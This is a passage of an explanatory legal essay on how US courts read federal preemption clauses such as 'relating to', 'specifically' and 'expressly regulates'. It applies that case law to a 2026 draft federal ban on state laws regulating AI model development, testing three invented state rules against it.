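# How courts decide whether a law targets a technology or merely applies to it, and which state AI safety rules would survive a federal ban

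## Federal bans on state laws, and the one proposed for AI models

In the United States, Congress and the states often make law on the same subject. A valid federal statute displaces state law if Congress wrote that into the statute or if the two laws cannot work side by side. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress rarely wants to displace every state law that touches a subject, though. A federal statute on airlines may cancel state rules about fares but leave state theft law in force at airports. Judges therefore often have to decide whether a state law targets the subject Congress reserved for itself or is a general law that happens to reach it.

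States including California, New York and Illinois have passed or proposed laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives proposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Their draft does not define that phrase. Courts have interpreted similar phrases in other federal statutes for decades, and those cases are the best available guide to which state AI rules would survive the ban.

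### How federal law displaces state law

The rule comes from the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes valid federal statutes part of "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them. A company can raise preemption as a defence when a state official or an injured person sues it, or it can sue first and ask a court to stop state officials from enforcing the state law.

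Conflict preemption needs no special wording in the federal statute. Judges find it where nobody could obey both laws. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal rules required makers of generic drugs to use the same warning label as the brand-name version, while injured patients argued that state law required a stronger one. The manufacturers could not lawfully do both on their own, so the Supreme Court ruled for them. Judges also find a conflict where a state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal standard let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, but a driver hurt in a 1987 Honda argued that state tort law had required an airbag. The Court held that federal law preempted her claim because it would have interfered with the mix of devices that federal regulators wanted on the road.

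(Courts recognise a further form, field preemption, where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room at all. The proposal for AI models does not depend on it.)

Under express preemption, by contrast, Congress writes into the statute which state laws must give way. The reach of this preemption clause depends on a few words. A clause that displaces every state law "relating to" a subject covers more than one that displaces only laws "specifically regulating" it, though how much more is hard to determine. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists state laws that stay in force. These are usually laws of general applicability, whose duties fall on everyone or on many industries, such as negligence or fraud law.

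A savings clause gives less protection than its wording suggests, because a state law that falls outside a statute's express ban can still be blocked if it conflicts with federal law. The savings clause in *Geier* provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law (the body of law that judges develop case by case). The majority accepted that this clause kept the statute's express ban from blocking the driver's suit, but held that the suit failed anyway because it conflicted with federal law.

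From *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947) onwards, the Supreme Court favored the states in such cases by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace their traditional powers over matters like health and safety unless it made that purpose clear. As late as *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Court said that if a preemption clause has two plausible readings, judges should ordinarily choose the one that preserves the state law.

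*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) changed how courts begin to interpret a federal clause that expressly overrides state law. Puerto Rico's public utilities owed more than $20 billion, and the island had passed its own statute to let them restructure the debt. Investment funds that held the bonds sued, relying on a clause of the federal Bankruptcy Code under which a state law for restructuring a municipality's debts cannot bind creditors who do not consent. The Court sided with the funds by five votes to two. Because the Code contained an express pre-emption clause, Justice Thomas wrote for the majority, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption". Judges were instead to read the plain wording of the clause, which he considered the best evidence of what Congress wanted.

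Federal appeals courts have applied this sentence differently. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, followed it as written in *Dialysis Newco v. Community Health Systems* (2019). In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a case about a hip implant, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, kept the presumption for claims in areas that states have traditionally regulated, reasoning that *Franklin* had not involved such an area. States have traditionally protected people from dangerous products, so a state defending an AI safety rule would cite *Shuker*. In most courts, though, it would probably have to argue from the words of the ban alone.

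### Section 121 of the draft Act

The words at issue come from the Great American AI Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It was a discussion draft, meant to draw comments before formal introduction, and four more members, two from each party, joined in releasing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors called many of the state efforts "serious work" but argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

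Under section 121, the preemption clause of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no state, city or county could "establish" or enforce a law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and none could "continue in effect" one that it already had. Because of the words "continue in effect", the ban would cover existing statutes as well as new ones.

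Section 121 is worded as an order to the states, but it is probably constitutional under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply tell state legislatures what they can and cannot enact, and that a preemption clause must rest on a federal law that governs private conduct. The same opinion approved of the clause in the Airline Deregulation Act, which also addresses the states, because in substance it gives airlines a right to set fares and routes free of state rules. Section 121 would in substance give developers a similar right to build models free of state rules aimed at that activity.

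Three definitions determine what the clause covers. The first is in section 101 of the same draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in the copy that Trahan's office posted. It defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that a machine learning process has calculated from training data and that define a mathematical function from inputs to predicted outputs. The model is the learned numbers. An AI system is the product or service built around the model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and the clause does not mention systems.

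Development is what a developer does to a model before deployment. It includes setting the objectives of training, doing the training, "fine-tuning" (further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose), and "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment", whether a model meets the safety or capability thresholds that apply to it. The last item is important because it puts safety testing before release in the area that the ban would close to the states. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version, so a hospital group that adapted a public model to its own records could qualify as a developer.

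Under section 121 of the draft Act, development ends when a model is deployed, which means made "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". The section does not specify to whom. The Act's general definition of deployment, which concerns frontier models, requires making the model available "to a third party" and excludes access given for development or assessment. If a company lets its own engineers use a new model for months before releasing it to customers, it has arguably deployed the model under section 121, though not under the general definition. A state rule about that internal use might then fall outside the ban.

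The ban also covers more models and companies than the federal duties that would replace the state ones. Those duties, in sections 111 and 112, apply only to companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that develop frontier models, which the draft defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte lists the main duties. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed outside auditor. Critical safety incidents must be reported to a federal office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Section 121, the ban, applies to "any" AI model. It would therefore cover a state rule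 on how small companies train small models, and sections 111 and 112 would not replace that rule.

Three provisions save some state laws and powers from the ban. The first protects any state law "of general applicability" and any existing common-law remedy, such as a suit for negligence. The second protects laws that apply to activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including rules on offering or using a system, product or service that incorporates one. The third protects the powers that the draft Act itself would give to states. For example, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day if a large developer broke the audit rules. All three begin "Nothing in this section preempts", so they limit only section 121. Under *Geier*, a developer could still argue that a negligence verdict conflicts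 with the federal duties in section 111.

Section 121 would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and sections 111 and 112 would lapse on the same day. The ban would bind states from enactment, because the draft sets no later starting date for it, but large developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor.

The operative clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but the findings just above it give the purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and the sponsors' summary also uses "targeting". The two words could lead to different results for a law that aims at something else but incidentally regulates development. The central dispute over the section is what "specifically regulating" requires.

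### The 2025 moratorium, and where the draft stands

Congress considered a much broader ban a year earlier. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for requirements that applied equally to comparable technology. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Section 121 would last three years instead of ten, and it covers the making of models while leaving the use of AI systems to the states. It also comes with federal safety duties, whereas the 2025 ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

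The narrower preemption proposal still brought Trahan significant pushback, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' own commission on AI came out against the 269-page draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft Act was still a draft in July 2026, when LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, published a commentary on it. On 23 July, the draft's sponsors instead introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was drawn from the larger one, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill went to two House committees (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The sponsors' summary still mentioned uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to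 Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In September the Senate took up the idea. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell how far the override went. Within days, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for a federal "floor", a minimum that states may exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Section 121 is closer to a ceiling, at least for model development.

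Late in 2026, support grew for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. On 19 November, three House members from both parties published the outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious frontier AI bills, along with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act of Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

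Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire and have to be reintroduced, so section 121 is unlikely to become law as written. But members of Congress have sought a ban on state AI laws at least three times in about eighteen months, with different wording each time. Section 121 is the most careful public attempt so far to separate laws about building AI from laws about using it, a problem that anyone drafting the next ban will also face.

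### Three test rules and four questions

Real state statutes impose many duties at once, which makes it hard to see which feature of a law decides a case. Three invented rules, each with a single duty, are easier to follow across legal tests.

- The training rule: nobody may start a training run above 10^26 operations without filing a safety plan with the state.
- The sale rule: nobody may offer in the state an AI service whose model has not passed a test for help with weapons.
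- The care rule: any business whose negligence causes injury is liable.

The training rule uses the threshold from the draft Act's definition of a frontier model, and it looks like what section 121 is meant to stop. The care rule is ordinary negligence law, which the first savings provision expressly protects. The sale rule is harder to classify because it applies when a service is offered, which the second savings provision leaves to the states, but a developer would have to run the test, and perhaps retrain the model, before release.

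Courts that sort laws of this kind repeatedly ask four questions. The first is what the law names. The training rule names AI training, the sale rule names an AI service, and the care rule names no technology. A judge who stops there is applying a facial test, which considers only what the words of the state law name and regulate.

The rules also differ in whom they bind. Only a few companies could break the training rule. The sale rule binds everyone who offers an AI service in the state, including a shop that rents a model and has never trained one. The care rule binds the shop and the developer, as well as businesses that have nothing to do with AI, such as a bakery.

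Under the functional test, a court considers what the law makes people do, whatever its wording. This can reverse the first answer. The sale rule is worded as a rule about sales, but if the only way to comply is to change how a model is built, a court may treat it as a rule about building models. The same argument could apply to the care rule once a jury has found a developer negligent for the way it trained a model.

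Last, a court may ask whether the law treats like cases alike. To answer, it needs a comparator, meaning a similar person, product or transaction whose treatment it can compare with that of the one in dispute. If a chemistry database or a human consultant could give the same help with weapons without facing a test, the sale rule singles out AI. If nothing else gives comparable help, AI has no comparator, and the rule may be no more discriminatory than a licensing law for explosives.

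## Laws that name a subject or are "specifically" about it

Congress has no standard wording for a ban on state laws. The common trigger phrases, from broadest to narrowest in ordinary meaning, are "relating to", "with respect to", "regulating", "specifically" (attached to another word) and "expressly regulates". This ranking is only a rough guide, because judges have read some broad phrases narrowly, and an exception elsewhere in a statute can matter more than the trigger phrase. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, places section 121's "specifically regulating" between "relating to" and "expressly regulates", and notes that no existing preemption statute uses it.

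### "Relating to" and the "reference to" test

Courts have interpreted "relating to" most extensively in pension law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the pension, health and other benefit plans that private employers set up. It displaces state laws insofar as they "relate to any employee benefit plan". Justice Thomas combined two decades of decisions on those words into one test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement v. Dillingham Construction* (1997). A state law relates to benefit plans if it makes "reference to" them or has a "connection with" them.

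A law makes the forbidden reference if it acts immediately and exclusively on ERISA plans, as a Georgia law did in *Mackey v. Lanier Collection Agency* (1988). Georgia let creditors garnish money owed to a debtor, meaning they could seize it to pay the debt, but exempted ERISA benefits. The Court struck down the exemption because it singled out ERISA plans, even though it was meant to help them. The general garnishment law still applied to the plan in the case.

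A law also counts as making a forbidden reference to ERISA plans if it could not operate without them. In *Ingersoll-Rand v. McClendon* (1990), a Texas worker claimed that his employer had fired him to avoid paying into his pension. Texas courts were willing to treat that as wrongful dismissal, but the claim depended on the existence of a pension plan, so ERISA displaced it.

*Dillingham* shows how little it can take to escape this test. California required contractors on public works to pay the prevailing wage, but let them pay less to apprentices from state-approved training programmes. A subcontractor on a Sonoma County jail paid the lower wage to apprentices from an unapproved programme. When the state objected, the contractors argued that ERISA displaced the wage law, because an apprenticeship programme with a separate fund counts as a benefit plan. Thomas agreed that this programme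 was a plan. But ERISA does not cover a programme that a single employer pays for out of its ordinary budget, and California would approve either kind. The wage law therefore did not depend on ERISA plans and made no reference to them.

In the spring of 1994, California had 175 programmes run jointly by employers and unions, all of which needed separate funds, and 13 run by one side alone. More than nine in ten were therefore ERISA plans, but the U.S. Supreme Court still found that the law made no reference to such plans, since nobody had shown that all 13 of the others were plans too. The Court looked at how the law worked, and did not count it against the law that it fell mostly on ERISA plans in practice. A federal court used the same reasoning on a local ordinance about pay and benefits for hotel workers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Mandatory State Wage and Benefit Ordinance Not Preempted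 by ERISA*. The ordinance survived because a hotel could comply without a benefit plan, by paying staff an extra $5 an hour.

The "reference to" test is close to a facial test, though a judge may have to look beyond the statute itself. (Read alone, California's labour code seemed to approve only the joint programmes. Thomas found the wider category in the state's regulations.)

Under the "connection with" test, a judge considers the purpose of ERISA and the state law's effect on benefit plans. In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983), the Court found that New York's Human Rights Law, a broad ban on discrimination, had a connection with ERISA plans because it stopped employers from structuring them in a way that disadvantaged pregnant workers. New York also required hospitals to add surcharges of 9 to 24 percent to the bills of patients with certain insurers, which pushed benefit plans towards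 other insurers. The Court upheld the surcharges in *Travelers* (1995) because they influenced the plans' choices without binding them to any. Thomas treated California's wage law the same way, since it gave training programmes a reason to seek state approval but did not require it.

Justice Scalia joined the *Dillingham* opinion but thought that applying the words "relate to" literally was "doomed to failure", because everything is related to everything else. By his count, the Court had already decided 14 cases about which state laws ERISA displaces. He wanted the Court to admit that the words identified a field of law and did not provide a test.

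If section 121 displaced laws "relating to" model development, the training rule would be displaced because it acts immediately and exclusively on training. The care rule would apply even if AI didn't exist, so it makes no reference to model development. It might still have a connection with it, since a verdict against a developer for careless training binds the developer as New York's Human Rights Law bound employers. *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) also applied "relating to" even to general consumer-protection law.

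The sale rule illustrates the problem that bothered Scalia. It cannot operate without AI models, and every model must first be developed. By that reasoning, every rule about an AI product refers to development, and the phrase has no limit. A judge would have to decide how narrowly to describe the reserved subject before applying the test.

### "With respect to"

The phrase "with respect to" sounds narrower than "relating to", but it can still cover a law that applies to everyone. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, states may not impose a requirement "with respect to a device" that differs from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federally approved balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. He sued under New York's ordinary law of negligence and product liability, and argued that a duty imposed on the makers of all products was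 not a requirement with respect to devices. Justice Scalia, writing for an eight-to-one majority, rejected this argument because the statute did not limit the ban to state duties that covered only devices, and because a jury verdict against the catheter's design would have required a different catheter.

In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the phrase "with respect to the transportation of property" did narrow a federal statute, which displaced state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies. A New Hampshire company towed Robert Pelkey's car while he was seriously ill, then disposed of it without paying him. The company argued that the statute blocked his suit. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed because it concerned what happened to the car in storage, after the transportation had ended.

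Whether "with respect to" covered a claim depended partly on the stage of the activity, but not on how general the state law was. If section 121 used the phrase, a developer could cite *Riegel* against the care rule whenever a plaintiff blamed an injury on training. A state could cite *Pelkey* to defend the sale rule, which applies to an offer made after development has ended. The developer would answer that the required test has to come before the offer. In both cases the court took a functional approach, looking at what the particular claim was about and not at the wording of the state law behind it.

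### "Regulates", as the insurance cases read it

ERISA preempts state laws that relate to benefit plans, but its savings clause preserves any state law that "regulates insurance". A party defending a state law under that clause therefore has to show that the law is specific to insurance. Under Section 121, by contrast, specificity would cause a state law to be preempted.

*Pilot Life Insurance v. Dedeaux* (1987) set the standard. Everate Dedeaux's employer's insurer repeatedly stopped and restored his disability benefits, and he sued for bad faith under Mississippi common law, which allowed punitive damages. Justice O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that, on a common-sense view of the word "regulates", a law must do more than affect insurance. It "must be specifically directed toward that industry". Mississippi's courts had come to associate bad faith with insurers, but the rule grew out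 of ordinary contract and tort law, and in principle any breach of contract could lead to punitive damages. The savings clause therefore did not protect the rule, and Dedeaux lost.

A rule derived from a general principle did qualify in *UNUM Life Insurance v. Ward* (1999). John Ward sent in proof of his disability after his policy's deadline. Under California law, an insurer could reject a late claim only if the delay had harmed it. The insurer argued that this rule merely applied an old principle disfavoring forfeitures in contracts of every kind. The Court found that California's judges had turned the principle into a fixed rule for insurance contracts alone, so the rule was specific to insurance and the savings clause preserved it.

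*Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller* (2003) addressed whom a law is directed at when it affects two groups. Kentucky required health insurers to admit to their networks any doctor willing to accept their terms. The insurers' side argued that this also regulated doctors, who could no longer join an exclusive network in return for more patients. Justice Scalia, again writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the statutes put no duty on doctors, and that any rule directed at one business will also stop others from dealing with it in ways the rule forbids.

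Scalia added a second requirement, that a law regulating insurance must substantially affect how insurers and policyholders pool risk. In his example, a state law that made insurance companies pay their janitors twice the minimum wage would not regulate insurance, even though it would bind only insurers.

This reading is mostly facial in deciding who is covered. The judge looks at whom the rule binds and, for judge-made law, whether courts apply it elsewhere. The risk requirement is functional.

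On the strength of *Pilot Life*, the care rule does not regulate AI development, even if most of the negligence suits in a state were about AI. *Ward* points to a limit. Suppose state judges turned ordinary negligence into a fixed duty that bound AI developers and nobody else, such as a duty to test every model for help with weapons. That rule would resemble California's rule on late claims, and its general origin would not make it general. (Section 121's separate protection for common-law remedies might still save it.)

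*Miller* is more useful to a state than either of those cases. The sale rule binds whoever offers the service, and it affects developers further up the chain much as Kentucky's insurance law affected doctors. By Scalia's reasoning, that effect does not make developers the law's target. The janitor example also matters when the same company trains and sells a model, because a law on water use, for instance, can apply only to AI developers without regulating AI development.

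If "regulates" already means "specifically directed toward", as in these cases, the word "specifically" in section 121 of the draft Act is either redundant or narrows the ban further. Judges try to give effect to every word of a statute, so a state would argue for the narrower ban. A developer could reply that the drafters were spelling out the meaning the Court had already given "regulates".

### "Specifically": hazardous waste and bank insurance

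The Supreme Court came closest to the words of section 121 in a case about hazardous waste. In 1988 Illinois passed two laws to license crane operators and labourers at certain waste sites. Applicants needed at least 40 hours of training in Illinois and had to pass a written exam. Crane operators also needed 4,000 hours of experience (500 eight-hour days). Federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules already required 40 hours of instruction for workers exposed to hazardous waste, but only three days in the field. A trade association of waste companies sued.

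Illinois labelled the laws as environmental protection and gave them two purposes, job safety and protection of the public. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (O'Connor, 1992), the Supreme Court considered what should happen to such a "dual impact" law when federal law reserves only one of its two subjects. The trial judge had upheld most of the Illinois scheme because it had a substantial purpose apart from job safety. The Court rejected that approach by five votes to four, reasoning that a state could otherwise regulate workers as strictly as it liked by announcing some other aim.

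The majority asked instead about the law's effect on the reserved subject. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, a state requirement that "directly, substantially, and specifically regulates occupational safety and health" is a workplace safety standard, whatever else it does. General laws on traffic or fire safety are not such standards, even if they affect worker safety directly and substantially, because they regulate workers "simply as members of the general public". The word "specifically" is therefore the main protection for general laws.

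Illinois also argued that a licence does not regulate safety at work because it is a precondition for taking a job. The Court answered that OSHA's own rules require workers to get a certificate before they may handle hazardous waste.

*Gade* is strong evidence on section 121, but it did not interpret the same words. Federal law lets a state run its own workplace safety programme if the Secretary of Labor approves the plan. About half the states had approval at the time, but Illinois did not. The Court considered what that arrangement implied for unapproved state rules, and the phrase "directly, substantially, and specifically" was its own. Four justices in the majority thought the preemption was implied. Justice Kennedy, the fifth vote, found it in the text of the statute but accepted the same test. The Court did not decide which parts of the Illinois laws were preempted.

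The *Gade* test looks at a law's actual purpose and effect, but a judge also has to compare the people the law covers with the general public. The training rule fails this test even if the state's only stated aim is to protect the public from weapons. The care rule passes for the same reason the fire code does. The sale rule is specific to AI, and after *Gade* a state could not defend it merely by calling the required model test a precondition for selling. It is less clear whether the sale rule regulates AI "directly", because a developer has to retrain its model or stay out of the state only if the model fails.

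*Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996) gives a more literal reading of "specifically". Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute overrides state insurance law only if it "specifically relates to the business of insurance". A 1916 federal statute allowed national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people to sell insurance, and Florida forbade most such sales. Barnett Bank bought an insurance agency in a small Florida town, and the state ordered it to stop selling.

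Justice Breyer held for a unanimous Court that the 1916 statute specifically related to insurance and so overrode Florida's law. He took "specifically" to mean explicitly. His example was that a statute about "business activity" would include insurance only by implication, whereas one about "finance, banking, and insurance" names it. Congress had wanted to protect state insurance law from federal statutes that affected insurance inadvertently, and the 1916 statute covered insurance deliberately. It did not matter that the statute was also a banking law.

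This test looks only at a law's wording, and it gives clear answers for two of the rules. The training rule names training, so it would not survive. The care rule covers "any business", which includes AI developers only by implication, so it is safe. The sale rule is about offering services, but it also mentions a test that the model must pass, and the draft Act counts evaluation before release as part of development. Because a law can be specifically about two things, even a literal judge might find that the sale rule names the reserved subject. A state could reduce the risk by forbidding anyone to offer an AI service that gives help with weapons, without saying how the seller must prevent that help.

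### "Expressly regulates": the CAN-SPAM Act

The closest internet statute is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which sets national rules for commercial email. Its preemption clause, 15 U.S.C. § 7707(b), displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" the sending of commercial messages by email, but it spares such a law so far as the law prohibits "falsity or deception" in those messages. A separate savings clause preserves state laws "not specific to electronic mail", including trespass, contract and tort law, and other state laws to the extent that they concern fraud or computer crime. Bullock reads "expressly regulates" as a facial test, meaning that it depends on the text of the state law.

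Mark Mumma, who ran a small web company in Oklahoma City and a site called sueaspammer.com, was among the first to test the exception. He received eleven email offers from Cruise.com, a travel seller. The emails contained some errors, including a "from" address the company no longer used, but each had an unsubscribe link, a postal address and a toll-free number. Mumma declined to use the link and threatened to sue, but the travel companies sued him first. His company counterclaimed under federal law and Oklahoma's email statute, which appeared to penalise mistakes as well as lies.

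Wilkinson (2006) rejected the state claims for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, in *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics*. He read "falsity" alongside "deception" and concluded that Congress meant wrongful conduct of the kind tort law covers, though the word can also mean simple inaccuracy. If states could punish every harmless error, the exception would "virtually swallow the preemption clause itself". He also relied on the Act's finding that an email address does not reveal where its owner lives. Senders would therefore have to assume that the strictest state's law applied to every message, and Oklahoma's rule would become the national one.

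Wilkinson began from the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court has since withdrawn for express clauses, and the state law lost even so.

Two smaller rulings in the case bear more directly on general laws. Mumma's company also sued for trespass to chattels, the common-law wrong of interfering with someone's belongings. The Fourth Circuit agreed that CAN-SPAM does not displace such claims, because they are not specific to email, but it rejected this one because eleven emails had done no real harm to the company's computers. The company also sued under Oklahoma's general consumer-protection statute, arguing that any breach of the email statute breached that one too. Because this claim depended on the email statute, CAN-SPAM displaced it as well, so a state cannot revive a displaced rule by enforcing it through a general law.

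The Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, followed *Omega* three years later in *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009). James Gordon, who collected spam in order to sue over it, relied on a Washington statute that forbids commercial emails that misrepresent or obscure their point of origin. The state's attorney general urged the judges to read the statute as covering only deception. They declined because a Washington court had given the words their broad dictionary meaning, which could cover a clerical error. Federal law therefore displaced Gordon's claim about the origin of the emails, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Deals Blow to "Professional" CAN-SPAM Complaint Mills* (2009) reported. A later plaintiff lost for a similar reason, in a decision available on FindLaw. LinkedIn members had sent him marketing through the site, and because the emails did come from LinkedIn's domain, their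 origin was not false in the sense that *Omega* required.

Gordon had also complained about misleading subject lines, but he lost that claim for lack of evidence, so the court did not have to decide whether federal law displaced it. Other plaintiffs have since won on that question. One sued Nike over emails with subject lines such as "2 days only" for sales that lasted longer. According to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act*, Judge Robart refused to dismiss the case because Congress had expressly exempted laws against deception from the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington ruled the same way in a suit against the cosmetics chain Ulta. By early 2026 the retailers' preemption argument had failed each time, according to Kelley Drye's *Update on the Wave of CEMA Lawsuits* (2026). The shoe company Skechers lost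 on it in May, the National Law Review reported. These are early rulings by trial judges, but they fit with *Omega*, since a false deadline is meant to make people buy, while an outdated return address is usually a mistake.

The email statutes in these cases all named commercial email, so the judges had no difficulty with the "expressly regulates" part of the clause and argued over the exception instead. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a state law that affects a subject without naming it. The trespass claim in *Omega* comes closest to that situation.

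If section 121 had CAN-SPAM's wording, the training rule would be preempted and the care rule would survive. The sale rule would have its best chance of surviving under this wording, particularly if the state left out the reference to a model test. A developer's best argument against it would come from Wilkinson's treatment of the exception. Section 121 protects state laws on activities after deployment. If a state could dictate how models are trained by attaching the requirement to their sale, that exception would defeat the ban.

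## Laws that apply to everyone

Negligence law requires reasonable care from surgeons, bakers and software companies, which makes it the usual example of a law of general applicability. Contract law, fraud law and the states' consumer-protection statutes also qualify. Federal AI bills would often exempt such laws from preemption, but lawyers disagree about which laws belong in the category. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, was sure only that it excludes laws that single out AI, and he expected courts to disagree about the rest.

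Congress can displace a general state law, such as negligence law, as readily as a state's airline code, and the wording of the federal statute decides whether it has. Applying that wording is difficult because a general law can produce a specific requirement. Negligence law does not mention pacemakers, but a jury that blames a pacemaker's wiring for an injury in effect requires the manufacturer to change the wiring. If federal law reserves the design of pacemakers to the federal government, a judge can consider either the general law or the specific requirement, and the Supreme Court has done both.

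### Airlines and the "irrational loophole"

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 to let competition set fares, and it barred states from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an airline. In 1987 the states' attorneys general adopted detailed guidelines on how airlines should advertise fares, which they planned to enforce through general state laws against deceptive business practices. The airlines sued first and won 5–3 in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992).

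Texas had argued that the federal ban covered only state laws addressed to airlines. Justice Scalia called this an "utterly irrational loophole", because a general statute applied to fares could damage the federal scheme as much as a special one. But he said a state law survives if its effect on fares is too "tenuous, remote, or peripheral", and he did not suggest that airlines might escape state gambling laws.

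Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court found a kind of general law that the ban did not reach. American had reduced the value of frequent-flyer miles its customers had already earned. The customers sued in Illinois under the state's consumer-fraud statute and for breach of contract. Justice Ginsburg held that the airline statute blocked the consumer-fraud claim, as in *Morales*. The contract claim could go ahead because a court that holds an airline to its own promise does not impose state policy on it.

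*Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) tested how far that exception went. Northwest had expelled Rabbi Binyomin Ginsberg from its frequent-flyer programme for complaining too often, and the programme's terms left such decisions to the airline. Ginsberg relied on a common-law rule that parties to a contract must deal with each other in good faith. A unanimous Court held, in an opinion by Justice Alito, that judge-made rules have the force of law just as statutes do. Minnesota did not let parties contract out of the duty of good faith, so the duty was imposed by the state rather than the airline, and federal law displaced the claim.

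The distinction between promises and state-imposed duties would also apply to AI. If a developer falsely assured a hospital in a contract that it had kept patient records out of its training data, the hospital could sue for breach of that promise even under a very broad ban. A patient without a contract with the developer would have to sue under negligence law or a privacy statute and show that the ban left that law in force.

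### When a verdict counts as a "requirement"

Federal law on medical devices bars state "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued under Florida common law after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. She blamed a faulty lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart. The device had reached the market through a shorter review open to products that resemble older ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of about 20 hours on an application of that kind, compared with about 1,200 on a full approval.

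The Court let her claims proceed. The majority saw no conflict between Florida's general duties to manufacture carefully and to warn buyers of danger, and the federal rules, which were also general. It compared the state duties to fire codes and zoning rules, which a device factory must also obey.

Justice Breyer supplied the fifth vote for that part of the ruling, but he disagreed that a tort verdict could hardly ever be a state "requirement". He imagined a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. He reasoned that this rule would plainly displace a state regulation requiring a one-inch wire, so it should also displace a jury's finding that using a wire longer than one inch is negligent. Four other justices agreed that a verdict could be a "requirement".

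That reasoning decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the case of the burst balloon catheter. The catheter had gone through full federal approval, so it was subject to federal requirements specific to it, and a verdict against its design would have contradicted them. Justice Scalia thought a jury's judgment deserved, if anything, less deference than a state regulator's, because a jury sees the patient the design injured but not the patients it helped.

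In *Altria v. Good*, decided the same year, the Court instead allowed a suit based on a general duty. Smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris under the state's general statute on unfair trade practices. They said the company had deceived them by advertising "light" cigarettes as lower in tar and nicotine when it knew that smokers made up the difference by inhaling more deeply. Federal law barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" for cigarette advertising. By five votes to four, the Court held that this did not bar the suit, because Maine's rule was based on a duty not to deceive, which applies to sellers of anything.

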